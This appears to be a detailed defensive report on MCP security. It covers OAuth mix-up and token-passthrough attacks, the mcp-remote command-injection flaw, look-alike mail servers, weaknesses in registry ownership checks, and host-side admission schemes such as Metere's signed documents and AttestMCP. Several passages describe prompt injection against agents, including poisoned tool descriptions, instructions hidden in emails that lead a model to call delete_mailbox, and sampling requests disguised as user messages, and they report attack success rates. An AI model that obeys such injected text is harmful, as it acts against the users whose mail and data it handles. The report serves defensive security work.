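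This only works if the honest authorization server sends `iss`. If the parameter is missing, a client rejects the response only when the metadata it recorded for the authorization server states that the server sends `iss`. In a mix-up, the client has recorded the attacker's metadata, which won't include that statement. Users of a provider that omits `iss` are therefore exposed even if their clients follow every rule. The July 2026 revision only recommends that authorization servers send `iss`, though a later one is expected to require it. Some products already send it, and Duende Software (2026) says its IdentityServer does so by default.

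OAuth also lets a client defend against mix-ups by using a separate return address for each authorization server. Lauber (2026) rejected this option in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, the proposal behind the change, because the file that describes a client is static and can't list an address for every authorization server the client may encounter. She also warns that if an authorization server advertises the `iss` parameter, logins will fail on hosts that don't yet extract it from the browser's return address and pass it to the SDK.

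Mix-ups matter more in MCP than in ordinary web logins, where thousands of applications normally share one login provider. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that in MCP, one host instead deals with many authorization servers, some of which it discovers while running.

### Token passthrough

The mail server must check that each token it receives was meant for it, and must not forward the token. *Token passthrough* means skipping that check and forwarding the client's token to the API behind the server.

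When the mail server calls the provider's storage API, MCP requires it to act as an OAuth client and obtain a separate token for that API. Forwarding the assistant's token instead would save the developer from managing a second set of credentials, but the API would have to accept that token, so anyone holding it could call the API directly and avoid the mail server's usage limits and monitoring. The API's logs might also attribute the request to the wrong party, and somebody with a stolen token could use the mail server as a relay.

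A server with its own token can still become a confused deputy. Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's API and use the same identifier with that company's authorization server for every client. After the employee has approved the proxy once, the authorization server may leave a cookie in the browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can register a client with the proxy and send the employee a link. When the employee clicks it, the authorization server accepts the cookie as approval, and the proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. To prevent this, the proxy must ask for the employee's consent for each new client before it forwards a request to the authorization server.

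### What is mandatory, and what was new in July 2026

Tabata (2026) stresses in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that most of these mechanisms predate the July 2026 revision. Tigera dates the mandatory `resource` parameter to June 2025, and Dissanayaka dates mandatory PKCE with SHA-256 to November 2025. The requirements below apply to implementations that follow MCP's authorization rules.

| Check | Attack it stops | Requirement | In MCP since |
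|---|---|---|---|
| Protected resource metadata | An outsider steers the client to the wrong authorization server | Server must publish it, client must use it | Before July 2026 |
| Issuer in the authorization server's metadata | One authorization server poses as another | Client must check | July 2026, restating an older OAuth rule |
| Credentials stored by issuer | A client's secret reaches the wrong authorization server | Client must do this | July 2026 |
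| PKCE with SHA-256 | A thief uses a stolen authorization code | Client must use it | November 2025 |
| `resource` parameter and audience | One server reuses a token at another | Client must send the parameter, server must check the audience | June 2025 |
| `iss` in the response | Mix-up | Client must check it if present, authorization server should send it | July 2026, previously encouraged |

The July revision also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, an older way for a client to register with an authorization server. It remains available for authorization servers that can't yet read a client's description from a web address.

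The `iss` check and the storage of credentials by issuer, which Tigera groups under the heading "Knowing which server you're actually talking to", let the client know which authorization server it is talking to. To identify the MCP server itself, the client still has only an address and a certificate for that address.

### The mcp-remote flaw

The flow makes a client fetch and open several addresses from an unknown server before anybody has logged in. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (July 2025), by the software security company JFrog, showed that a malicious server could exploit this to run commands on the user's computer through `mcp-remote`. This small program lets a host that can only launch local servers connect to remote ones.

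The user only had to add the server's address to the host's settings. When `mcp-remote` connected, the server required a login and sent metadata with a crafted string in place of the login page's web address. `mcp-remote` passed this string to a software library that opens web pages in a browser. On Windows, the library passed it to PowerShell, a command interpreter, which ran part of the string as a command. On macOS and Linux, an attacker could start programs but had less control over what they did.

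The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed the flaw on the day the vulnerability record was published and listed no exploitation (GCVE, 2025).

JFrog advises users to connect only to trusted servers and only over HTTPS. HTTPS helps in one of the two attack scenarios JFrog describes, where someone on the local network intercepts an unencrypted connection to a legitimate server. It doesn't help when the server itself is malicious, because such a server can also have a valid certificate.

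The security guide now requires clients to accept only web addresses for login pages and never to open them through a command interpreter. It also warns that a malicious server can put internal addresses in its metadata. A client inside a company's network might then fetch a page from an internal system or a cloud provider's credential service. This is server-side request forgery, except that the client makes the request. The guide recommends refusing private address ranges and checking every redirect.

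### A look-alike mail server

Suppose an attacker registers `mail-provider.example`, with a hyphen, and gets a certificate for it. The attacker publishes a setup guide that gives `https://mcp.mail-provider.example` as the mail server's address, and an employee copies it into the assistant's settings. The attacker can also run an authorization server, or name the real provider's authorization server in the look-alike server's metadata.

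| Check | Look-alike with its own authorization server | Look-alike that names the provider's authorization server |
|---|---|---|
| `serverInfo` | Shows the provider's name, proves nothing | Shows the provider's name, proves nothing |
| TLS certificate | Passes | Passes |
| Protected resource metadata | Passes | Passes |
| Issuer in the authorization server's metadata | Passes | Passes |
| Credentials stored by issuer | Passes | Passes |
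| PKCE | Passes | Passes |
| `iss` in the response | Passes | Passes |
| Token audience | Passes | Fails only if the provider's authorization server acts on the `resource` parameter |

If the look-alike has its own authorization server, it passes every check because the attacker controls both servers and can make their details match. The token it issues does not work at the real provider, but the assistant will still send the look-alike every email the employee asks it to send. The look-alike can also answer searches with invented mail or publish poisoned tool definitions, and the attacker can use its login page to ask for the employee's password. The hyphen in the browser's address bar would be the only clue, although a passkey, a login credential tied to one domain, would not work there.

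A more careful attacker would register the look-alike with the provider as an ordinary mail application. After the fake login, the look-alike would send the employee to the provider's real consent page to approve access to the mailbox. It could then return real search results and send real mail, as an honest proxy server would, while keeping copies. The employee might never notice anything wrong.

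The other version needs no fake login page, so the employee sees only the provider's own pages, with the assistant's real name on the request. The assistant asks for a token with the look-alike's address in the `resource` parameter. If the provider's authorization server acts on the parameter, it can refuse the request or issue a token that the real mail server must reject. If it ignores the parameter and issues its usual mailbox token, the assistant sends that token to the look-alike, even though it has followed every rule. The attacker can then use the token at the real mail server, where its audience is correct.

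To catch the look-alike in either version, someone has to compare its address with one from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the provider's contract, a company list of permitted addresses, or a registry that ties server names to publishers.

### Proposals for stronger server identity

Several groups want servers to publish more about themselves before a client connects. The best-supported proposal is the *server card*, a file with a remote server's name, version, description and addresses. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)*, the card deliberately omits the server's tools, which a client still has to request from the server. The project set up a working group for server cards in March 2026, and its *Server Card Charter* gives the purpose as helping clients find and use servers.

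Sources disagree about whether the card is finished. MCP Playground's *MCP Server Cards* lists the proposal as still open. Lumar's *MCP server card* reports that it has been an accepted, final extension since 6 October 2026. It also reports that nobody has published figures on the card's use. The card's location has changed too. The experimental version put it under `/.well-known/`, the standard folder for such files on a website, but Lumar found that by August the draft ruled this out and placed the card under the server's own MCP address.

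A finished server card would not expose the look-alike server, because its owner can publish a card with the provider's name on it. According to agent-feed's *MCP SEP*, cards "do not formalize identity beyond TLS". That proposal, from a single developer, would add digital signatures that clients verify with a *decentralised identifier*, a name that leads to a document containing its owner's public keys. With the type it uses, `did:web`, the client fetches the document from a web domain. A signature could show that a copied file came from the domain's owner, but the client would still have to know which domain was the right one.

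Two other proposals use DNS. Serra (2026), in *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism*, describes a DNS record and a file under `/.well-known/` that agents could check to find out whether a domain has an MCP server. Morrison (2026), in *Discovery of Model Context Protocol Servers via DNS TXT Records*, would put the server's address and a cryptographic identity into a record at `_mcp` under the domain. Publishing the identity in DNS could help if an intruder took over the web server but not the domain's DNS account, because the intruder couldn't replace the published identity. Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, which anybody can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Neither is a standard, and the spring 2026 versions were due to expire on 25 September and 8 October.

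All of these proposals depend on control of a domain, and the attacker controls the hyphenated one. Agent-Card's *AI Catalog*, a proposed format for listing AI tools and agents, includes an optional "Trust Manifest" that can carry attestations, which are signed statements that others can verify. An auditor or industry body could attest that `mailprovider.example` belongs to the mail provider. The attacker couldn't forge that signature, but could set up an auditor with an impressive name and sign a statement about the hyphenated domain. Each client would therefore need a list of the signers it accepts.

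## How do registries tie a server's name to its publisher?

A *registry* is a catalogue that maps server names to packages or network addresses. The official MCP Registry, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the directory site PulseMCP, is still in preview. It stores only metadata, such as a server's name, its description, where to get it and how to start it. A local server's code stays in a package registry such as npm, for JavaScript packages, or Docker Hub, for *container images* (programs bundled with everything they need to run).

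The employee who copied the hyphenated mail address had nothing to compare it with. A registry entry could provide that comparison if it linked the mail provider to a name, and the name to the right address. The official registry checks the link between publisher and name for every entry, but checks the link between name and software only for some kinds of server.

### Names and the proofs behind them

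A name in the registry consists of a domain name written backwards, a slash, and a word that the publisher chooses. The mail provider owns `mailprovider.example`, so it could publish `example.mailprovider/mail`. A developer without a domain can use a GitHub account instead. If the invoice reader's developer has the account `example-dev`, they can use names that start with `io.github.example-dev/`.

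The registry accepts four proofs of ownership, two based on GitHub and two on domains. The simplest is a GitHub login. The developer runs a command-line tool, `mcp-publisher`, which displays a code to enter on GitHub's website. GitHub then confirms the account to the registry.

Logging in this way lets developers publish only under their own account's names. To publish under an organisation's name, a person must be one of its Owners on GitHub, according to Model Context Protocol's authentication guide. Ordinary membership used to be enough, which let any member overwrite the organisation's entries. Even Owners can't currently use the interactive login for this, because GitHub returns an empty list of organisations to the registry. They must instead use a personal access token (a password substitute with selected permissions) or publish through GitHub Actions.

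GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build and release scripts, gives a running script a signed token that identifies the account the script belongs to. The registry accepts GitHub's signature as proof of that identity, so the developer doesn't have to store a separate secret for the registry.

For a domain-based name, the publisher generates a key pair and signs a timestamp with the private key. The registry looks for the public key in a DNS record on the domain or in a file at `/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth` on the domain's website. It fetches the file over HTTPS and doesn't follow redirects, so a key hosted elsewhere can't be used by forwarding the request. The DNS method also covers subdomains, according to the registry's software documentation on pkg.go.dev, while the file covers only the domain itself.

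All four methods show that somebody controlled an account or a domain when the server was published. In an organisation, more people may have that control than the Owners expect. The MCP Registry guide to GitHub Actions warns that if an organisation stores its publishing token as an ordinary repository secret, everyone who can change the repository can run code that reads the token. They can then use it to overwrite every server under the organisation's name, including those from other repositories. The guide most strongly recommends having a person approve each publication before the script can read the token.

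The proofs also depend on the registry's code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) describes a flaw in how the registry software handled GitHub Actions tokens. Separate installations accepted tokens with the same audience, so if a publisher sent a token to one installation, whoever controlled it could present the token to another and publish under that publisher's GitHub name. MCP servers check token audiences to prevent the same kind of reuse.

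The file-based proof had another flaw. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) describes how the registry tried to block internal network addresses when fetching the file but missed several IPv6 address formats. An attacker could exploit this for server-side request forgery without logging in.

### Publishing the invoice reader

Model Context Protocol's publishing tutorial uses an npm package and a GitHub login. For the invoice reader, the process would go like this:

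1. The developer adds the line `"mcpName": "io.github.example-dev/invoice-reader"` to `package.json`, the file that describes an npm package.
2. The developer publishes the package on npm, using an npm account.
3. The developer runs `mcp-publisher init`, which drafts a file called `server.json`, and corrects the draft where necessary.
4. The developer runs `mcp-publisher login github` and confirms the code on GitHub.
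5. The developer runs `mcp-publisher publish`. The registry checks that the GitHub account may use the name, then looks up the package on npm and compares its `mcpName` with the name in `server.json`.
6. If they match, the registry adds the entry, and anyone can find it through the registry's search interface.

The finished `server.json` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "io.github.example-dev/invoice-reader",
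  "title": "Invoice reader",
  "description": "Extract supplier, amount and bank account from PDF invoices",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "@example-dev/invoice-reader",
      "version": "1.0.0",
      "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The comparison in step 5 links two separate accounts. Adding the `mcpName` line requires permission to publish the npm package, and publishing the matching entry requires control of the GitHub account. An attacker who takes over only the GitHub account can't attach its name to another publisher's package, because that package won't contain the line.

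Anyone can still take the invoice reader's public code, add a few harmful lines, publish it on npm under a slightly different name, and list it under their own GitHub account. The copy passes both checks because its publisher owns the new package and the new name.

According to the Model Context Protocol registry's FAQ, nobody can edit the metadata of a published version. The developer has to submit a new version to change anything, including the package the entry points to.

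### From the name to the package

The registry looks for the server's name in a different place for each type of package. The table follows MCP Registry's *Package Types*, except for the last row, which comes from the page on remote servers.

| Type of server | Where its registry name must appear | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | `mcpName` in `package.json` | The registry |
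| PyPI (Python) or NuGet (.NET) package | An `mcp-name:` line in the README, which may be in a hidden comment | The registry |
| Cargo package (Rust) | An `mcp-name:` line in the visible text of the README | The registry |
| Container image | The label `io.modelcontextprotocol.server.name` | The registry |
| MCPB bundle | Nowhere, but the entry must include the file's SHA-256 hash | The client, before installation |
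| Remote server | Nowhere | Nobody |

An MCPB bundle is a ready-to-install file that the developer hosts on GitHub or GitLab. Its registry entry must include a hash, which lets a client detect whether somebody has replaced the file since the entry was written. The registry doesn't check that the hash is correct. According to the MCP Registry documentation, clients check it against the file, but the registry can't enforce this, so a client that skips the check will install whatever it downloads.

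The hash also doesn't show who owns the bundle. Anyone can download a public bundle, compute its hash and put both in an entry under their own name. According to the documentation, the download address must contain the letters "mcp", but this doesn't show who the publisher is.

The markers in the other package types show that the package's publisher agreed to the name, but they don't guarantee that its contents stay the same. This matters most for container images, which an entry may identify by a *tag* such as `1.0.0`. The owner can later move the tag to a different image that the registry never checked. An entry can avoid this by giving the image's *digest*, a hash of its contents, instead of the tag.

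### Remote servers

The registry doesn't check who controls a remote server's address. If the mail provider proves it owns `mailprovider.example`, it can publish an entry named `example.mailprovider/mail` that points to any public address. A publishing guide by the software vendor StackOne states that a remote server's address must be on the verified domain, but the MCP Registry documentation contradicts this.

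Several names can also point to the same address. A stranger could publish `io.github.stranger/mail` with the provider's real address, even if the provider already has an entry. Users would reach the real mail server, but the stranger writes the description and can specify extra HTTP headers for the client to send. After the entry has gained users, the stranger could also publish a second version that points somewhere else. The documentation therefore advises against inferring endorsement from a shared address, and against merging the settings of two entries that share one.

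Requiring matching domains would exclude the many small developers who run their servers on a hosting company's domain, as well as developers with only a GitHub name, who have no domain to match. But a host application can still compare the domains. If the name is `example.mailprovider/mail` and the address is `https://mcp.mailprovider.example`, both belong to the same domain owner. If the domains differ, the host could warn the employee or ask an administrator to approve the server.

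### A check that passed because it could not run

Until May 2026, the registry could skip the ownership check for container images. Ryan Vonbrubeck reported this flaw (CVE-2026-45781), and Corgea's *MCP Registry* reproduces his advisory, GHSA-2v5f-5r6w-p67r.

To read an image's label, the registry had to request the image's details from the service that stored it, often Docker Hub. The registry made these requests without logging in, and Docker Hub allows only 100 anonymous requests per IP address every six hours. Beyond that limit, Docker Hub returns HTTP status 429, "too many requests". When the registry received this response, it accepted the entry without checking the label. According to a comment in the code, this was intentional, to avoid blocking publishers at busy times.

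An attacker would need only a free GitHub account to cause the problem deliberately. The registry accepted three publication requests per second from one address, so a single machine could use up the 100 requests in about 33 seconds by submitting entries for images that lacked the label. Each submission would fail but still use up one request. The attacker could then submit an entry that paired a name such as `io.github.attacker/some-tool` with a well-known company's image, and the registry would accept it.

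Vonbrubeck tested the flaw on a local copy of the registry's code with a simulated image service. The code rejected the entry when the service replied that the image didn't exist, but stored it when the service replied with status 429. He did not try the attack on the live registry.

He rated the flaw as medium severity, but the registry's maintainer settled on low, 3.5 out of 10. The maintainer reasoned that the attacker could publish only under their own name, and that users would still receive the genuine image. That seems a fair judgement of the code. But the attacker would also write the entry's description and its instructions for starting the image, and a user who recognised the image might trust those too.

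The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail*, lists versions before 1.7.9 as affected. *MCP Registry*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives 14 May 2026 as the publication date and classifies the flaw as *failing open*, meaning the software allows an action when a security check breaks down. The registry's checks for npm, PyPI and NuGet packages already failed closed, so an error from those services stopped the server from being published.

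A check can pass, fail or be unable to run, and a program that can only accept or reject has to treat the last case as one of the other two. Accepting is risky, even though most interruptions are innocent and honest publishers dislike delays, because an attacker who can't pass a check may still be able to stop it from running, as in this case. For operators who don't want to turn publishers away, Corgea's copy of the advisory suggests holding the entry in a queue and checking it when the image service recovers. The entry shouldn't count as verified in the meantime.

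The same question applies to other checks on MCP servers. For example, clients often continue a login when the `iss` parameter is missing. A company choosing a scanner or gateway could ask the vendor what the product does when its database is unreachable, and whether it logs "not checked" separately from "passed".

### Imitations and names that change hands

An attacker who owns the look-alike domain `mail-provider.example` could publish an entry called `example.mail-provider/mail`. The domain proof would succeed because the attacker owns the domain. A host that compares the entry's name with its server address would also find a match, because both use that domain. The attacker could copy the real provider's title and description too, so the employee would have to notice the hyphen, just as with the web address.

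If the mail provider never registered the GitHub account `mailprovider`, somebody else can register it and publish `io.github.mailprovider/mail`. A reader who knows the naming rules can tell that this name proves control of a GitHub account and not of the company's domain, but few office workers will know those rules.

The MCP Registry's terms of service forbid entries that falsely imply a connection with someone else, but blocking such entries automatically would be difficult. A filter for similar names would also stop honest developers, since hundreds of them might reasonably call a server `mail`. An early registry FAQ described a plan to block names nearly identical to existing ones, but the measures now under consideration are stricter rate limits, AI-based spam detection and community reporting. The safest way to find a provider's entry is to look up the exact name given on the provider's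 own website or in its contract.

A name can also pass to a new owner. The registry grants names according to an account's current username, so if a developer gives up a username and another person takes it, that person could publish new versions under the old server name. The same could happen if a domain expires and someone else buys it. In both cases the registry would correctly identify who controlled the name, but a company that had approved the server before the change would be relying on a different publisher.

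### Moderation and scanning

The MCP Registry doesn't review a server's code before listing it. Its maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with bugs or known security vulnerabilities. Its moderation policy advises consumers to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". A look-alike server that secretly copied mail would count as malware, but somebody would first have to discover what it did and report it.

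To remove an entry, the maintainers usually change its status to "deleted". The metadata stays available through the registry's interface, and the operators of other catalogues that have copied the entry decide whether to drop it. A host that takes its list of servers from such a catalogue may therefore still offer a server that the official registry has removed.

The registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the catalogues that copy its data. But a remote server may have no package for npm to scan, and poisoned tool definitions are hard to catch because scanners mostly look for harmful code. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) concentrates on malicious tool metadata because it is descriptive text, which static analysis (the automated inspection of code) does not cover.

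### Listing sites and curated catalogues

Under the project's plan, most users will never see the official registry. Hosts are supposed to get their server lists from other catalogues, which copy the official data, perhaps once an hour, and can add ratings or reviews. These catalogues have to judge quality because the Model Context Protocol charter for the group that runs the registry excludes the ranking of servers from the group's work.

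In 2025, some listing sites did little to vet submissions. For *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), researchers submitted a malicious server they had built to three popular sites, Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama. They explained in the project's README how the server simulated malicious behaviour, but the submission succeeded anyway. The sites mainly asked for a name and a GitHub address, and they linked to the code on GitHub rather than hosting it.

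Reading the README alone would have been enough to identify the server, which makes the result more striking. A reviewer may have read it and seen no harm in an openly labelled experiment, so the test doesn't show how the sites would have treated a hidden attack. But an attacker would leave out the warning, and a site that accepts a server with the warning is unlikely to catch one without it. The sites may have tightened their procedures since then.

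When a site links to code on GitHub, the repository's owner can change the code after the site has listed it, and so can anyone who takes over the owner's account. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* includes such server hijacking in its threat model and describes public registries as lacking sufficient validation.

GitHub runs a curated catalogue and chooses which servers to include. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells developers to publish in the official registry first and then email GitHub to ask for inclusion. A listing therefore requires GitHub's approval as well as proof of ownership. This should keep out the crudest imitations, but it also makes the catalogue smaller, and an employee who can't find an invoice reader in it may look elsewhere.

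Catalogues can also sort publishers into levels such as "official", "verified" or "community". A label is useful only to someone who knows what the catalogue checked. "Verified" might mean that the publisher proved control of a domain, that staff confirmed the company behind the domain, or that somebody read the code. A domain check would not expose the look-alike mail server, but a check on the company probably would. None of these labels would reveal a vulnerability unless someone had also tested the server.

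It is hard to say how often people install an imitation server. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) surveyed 127 guides to installing MCP servers and identified four ways in which malicious servers reach users. It attributes 34% to *typosquatting*, which means registering a name that differs from a popular one by a small spelling mistake, such as `mcp-server-filesytem`. Compromised dependencies account for 28%, misleading tutorials for 23% and poorly vetted marketplaces for 15%. These percentages come from a survey of guides, so they shouldn't be read as shares of real attacks. The paper also attributes typosquatting to a lack of namespace protection in npm. This is only partly right, because npm offers names tied to an account, such as `@example-dev/invoice-reader`, but doesn't require developers to use them.

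In the same survey, 73% of the guides tell readers to run a server straight from a GitHub address with `npx`, without verifying what they download. An employee who follows one of these guides never looks at a registry entry, so the registry's proofs of ownership don't protect them.

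## How can a host decide which servers and tools to admit?

An employee who installs a server from a setup guide can bypass the registry but not the host, which can check a server however the employee found it. The host has three decisions to make:

- *Identification*: Which server is this? For the mail server, the TLS certificate ties the connection to `mcp.mailprovider.example`.
- *Admission*: Does the company want its assistant to use this server, and for how sensitive data?
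- *Tool authorisation*: Which of the server's tools may the model call?

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out that a typical host offers the model every tool a server lists as soon as the host connects. If a company connects its host to a mail provider's server and the provider later adds a `delete_mailbox` tool, the model gets that tool too, and a sentence in an email could lead the model to call it. OAuth doesn't help much, because it settles whether an employee may use the server, not whether the company wants the server as a source of tools.

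Metere proposes a check in the host that leaves MCP's messages unchanged. His company, Enclawed, already ships the check in its security-hardened gateway for AI agents.

### The signed document

The server's operator publishes a small file at a fixed path on the server's domain. The mail server's might look like this:

```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "example.mailprovider.mail",
  "publisher": "mail-provider",
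  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["mcp.mailprovider.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "mail-provider-2026",
  "signature": "(base64 text)"
}
```

The field `v` is the version of the file format, while `version` is the server's version. `clearance` is the most sensitive class of data the server may receive. `capabilities` must include `mcp-server`, because Enclawed uses the same format for signed software extensions and a host shouldn't mistake one for the other. The optional `netAllowedHosts` field lists the addresses at which the document is valid, and the optional `verification` field records how far the producer has verified the server. `signerKeyId` identifies the public key the host should use. The signature covers all the other fields.

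A signature covers exact bytes, so even reordering the fields would make verification fail. The signer and the host therefore sort fields and lists the same way before signing or verifying.

The default scheme ranks clearance levels as PUBLIC (0), INTERNAL (1), CONFIDENTIAL (2) and RESTRICTED (3), with two more levels above them. A server at level *s* may receive data that requires level *r* if rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*). Hospitals, banks and governments have their own schemes, and an organisation can define another. The document doesn't name its scheme, so the signer and the host have to agree on one beforehand.

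The host keeps a *trust root*, a list of the public keys it accepts. Each entry states the clearance levels that the key's holder may vouch for and can include an expiry date.

### One acceptance and two refusals

Suppose the company requires CONFIDENTIAL for mail. Its trust root contains the mail provider's key, approved up to CONFIDENTIAL, and the travel-booking firm's key, approved only up to INTERNAL. The host fetches a server's document, runs eight tests in order and stops at the first failure. The table shows the results for three servers: the real mail server; the look-alike with the hyphen, which has copied the provider's document; and the travel firm's server, which claims CONFIDENTIAL in its document.

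| Test | Mail server | Look-alike | Travel server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the capabilities include `mcp-server`? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Are there a key identifier and a signature? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Is the key in the trust root? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is the key still within its validity period? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. May this key vouch for this level? | Yes | Yes | No: refused |
| 6. Does the signature match the document? | Yes | Yes | Not run |
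| 7. Is the level high enough for the data? | Yes | Yes | Not run |
| 8. Is the document valid at this address? | Yes: admitted | No: refused | Not run |

The travel firm's genuine signature shows only that the firm signed the document, not how far the company trusts the firm. Without test 5, any accepted signer could promote its own server to the highest level. Test 6 detects if someone raises the level after the signer has signed. Test 7 depends on the task, since a server with a genuine INTERNAL document may be fine for the canteen menu but not for mail.

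Only test 8 stops the look-alike, because anyone can copy the public document. If the provider leaves out `netAllowedHosts`, the look-alike passes all eight tests. The field is only recommended, and Metere's example document omits it.

A host admits only a server that passes all eight tests, so their order affects the reason for a refusal and how much work the host does before refusing, but not whether it admits the server. Metere nevertheless calls the order relevant to security.

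Enclawed's product has a strict version, which refuses a server that fails verification, and an open version, which issues a warning but lets the host proceed. Both log each decision, and every log entry depends on a hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry later breaks the chain of hashes.

### Authorising individual tools

For each admitted server, the host stores the address, the required clearance level and a closed list of tools. For example, the company might allow the mail server's `search_mail` and `send_mail`. When the model requests a tool, the host checks the name against the list before contacting the server, and refuses the request if the tool isn't listed. It also repeats the document check at every call, so passing once doesn't admit a server indefinitely.

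A server without an entry can't receive calls, so the look-alike would be blocked unless an administrator had entered its address by mistake. The restriction is somewhat inconvenient because a useful new tool stays unavailable until somebody adds it.

The list belongs to the host, so it works even if the server publishes nothing. Metere started from this case when he wanted Enclawed's agent to use Google's MCP server for Gmail, which publishes no signed document of this kind. Enclawed therefore ships a signed extension that contains Gmail's address and a closed list of tools for reading mail and composing drafts, such as `search_threads` and `create_draft`. The signature on the extension replaces the document check, and the host still logs the connection. Enclawed then vouches for the connection, while the server's TLS certificate provides the evidence that the server is Google's.

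In this design the model still sees every tool definition the server lists, so a poisoned description of a forbidden tool could steer it into misusing `send_mail`, which is on the allowlist. A host can prevent this by removing tools that are not on the allowlist before it builds the context. The allowlist also checks names rather than arguments, so it does not stop the model from using an approved tool for a harmful purpose.

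The invoice reader has no web domain where it could publish a document. The host can still restrict which of the reader's tools the model may call, but a program running on the laptop can read files without a tool call.

### Metere's tests

Metere reports that the system passes all 48 of its automated tests, 20 of them adversarial. In the adversarial tests, the host refused 31 disguised tool names, including some with invisible characters and some with a second command attached. It admitted two valid documents and refused 12 invalid ones, each at the expected test. The servers were simulated, and a counter showed that no refused call reached the network.

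He then had Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, generate attacks. It produced 27,025 distinct tool names that weren't on the list and 14,378 forged documents, and the host refused every one. Against Google's live Gmail server, the host let an allowed tool through and blocked a forbidden one.

The large numbers of attempts add less evidence than they seem to, because the host compares names exactly and refuses any string that isn't on the list, whether a model produced ten of them or ten thousand. The forgeries failed because the model didn't have a private key. The tests are good at finding programming errors. The adversarial suite exposed one in an earlier version, which did not properly tie documents to addresses, and Metere added test 8 as a result. The tests don't measure how often poisoned text makes an agent misuse an allowed tool.

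Metere is the paper's only author, and his company would benefit if MCP adopted its format. He describes results from an AlgoVoi benchmark as independent, but he also thanks AlgoVoi's team for contributing to the paper. No outside group has confirmed the findings yet.

The specification contradicts itself at least once. Its rules require hosts to ignore unknown fields, but its formal schema forbids those fields. Two developers could therefore both follow the specification and disagree about whether the same document is valid, despite his claim that it leaves implementers nothing to guess.

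### Old documents and stolen keys

The signed document has no expiry date, and an expiry date for the signer's key is optional. Suppose the mail provider has a security problem and lowers its server from CONFIDENTIAL to INTERNAL. Someone who controls the web server could put the old document back, and it would still pass because its signature is still valid.

Revocation is also missing. If a thief copies the provider's private key, the company has to remove the matching public key from the trust root on every host. The strict version locks the trust root at startup so that an attacker can't add a key, which presumably means an administrator has to restart each host to remove one. Every document signed with the stolen key then stops working until the provider signs it again.

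The trust root limits which levels a key may sign for, but not which servers. A thief who stole the provider's key could sign a CONFIDENTIAL document for any server at any address. The host's own list of server addresses limits the damage, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

Metere lists short-lived documents and an online revocation service as future work. With an online service, each host would have to decide what to do when the service doesn't respond, which is the same problem the MCP Registry had with container images.

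### What happened to SEP 2809

Metere's design is also the subject of SEP 2809, a formal proposal to change MCP. He argues that separate vendor formats would have little value, because only hosts that already knew a server's format could interpret its document. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* listed the proposal as a draft on the Security Interest Group's agenda.

By late November, the proposal had not reached the Model Context Protocol list of accepted and final proposals, but this doesn't mean the project rejected it. The later Model Context Protocol charter still includes server identity, attestation and admission in the group's scope. However, the project's guidelines require a working group to sponsor a proposal, and an interest group may have to start one first.

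The proposal would also need an update, because it lets a server send the document in its reply to `initialize` instead of hosting it as a file on its domain, and the July revision removed that handshake message.

### AttestMCP

*Breaking the Protocol* proposes a more ambitious extension called AttestMCP. A certificate authority signs a certificate for each server, so hosts don't rely on keys that each company has chosen. The certificate lists broad capabilities, such as "tools" or "resources" (data that the host can read), and expires after a set period, which is one year in the paper's example. A certificate for "tools" covers both `search_mail` and `delete_mailbox`, so a company would still need an allowlist for individual tools.

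AttestMCP also protects messages from alteration and replay by adding a keyed hash, the time, and a random number that the sender uses only once to each message. The client rejects a message that is more than 30 seconds old or repeats a number.

The third addition is an origin tag for *sampling*, a feature that lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. A server could label its request as a message from the user, and none of the three hosts examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) showed the difference between such a request and a real user message. The origin tag identifies the server that the text came from. The extension also asks the user before data from one server goes to another.

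The experiment used 847 attack scenarios, five MCP servers and three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers ran the attacks on tools connected without MCP, then on the same tools through MCP, and then with AttestMCP added to the client.

| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
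| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The abstract states that MCP raises attack success by 23% to 41%. The table shows increases of 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points.

The experiment did not test the certificates separately from the other additions, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the improvement. A certificate can't stop an honest server from delivering an email that contains instructions. The paper attributes the largest gains to origin tags and the barrier between servers.

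The figures for that barrier are also hard to reconcile. In a separate comparison, attacks spread between servers 61.3% of the time without a barrier, 31.7% when the user had to approve each transfer, and 8.7% when all transfers were blocked. AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet its rate is 8.7%, the same as under a complete ban. Agents finished 87.4% of their tasks when the user could approve transfers but only 61.8% under the ban, so AttestMCP may not achieve both the low attack rate and the high completion rate. The measurements also rest on the assumption that users read every approval request carefully.

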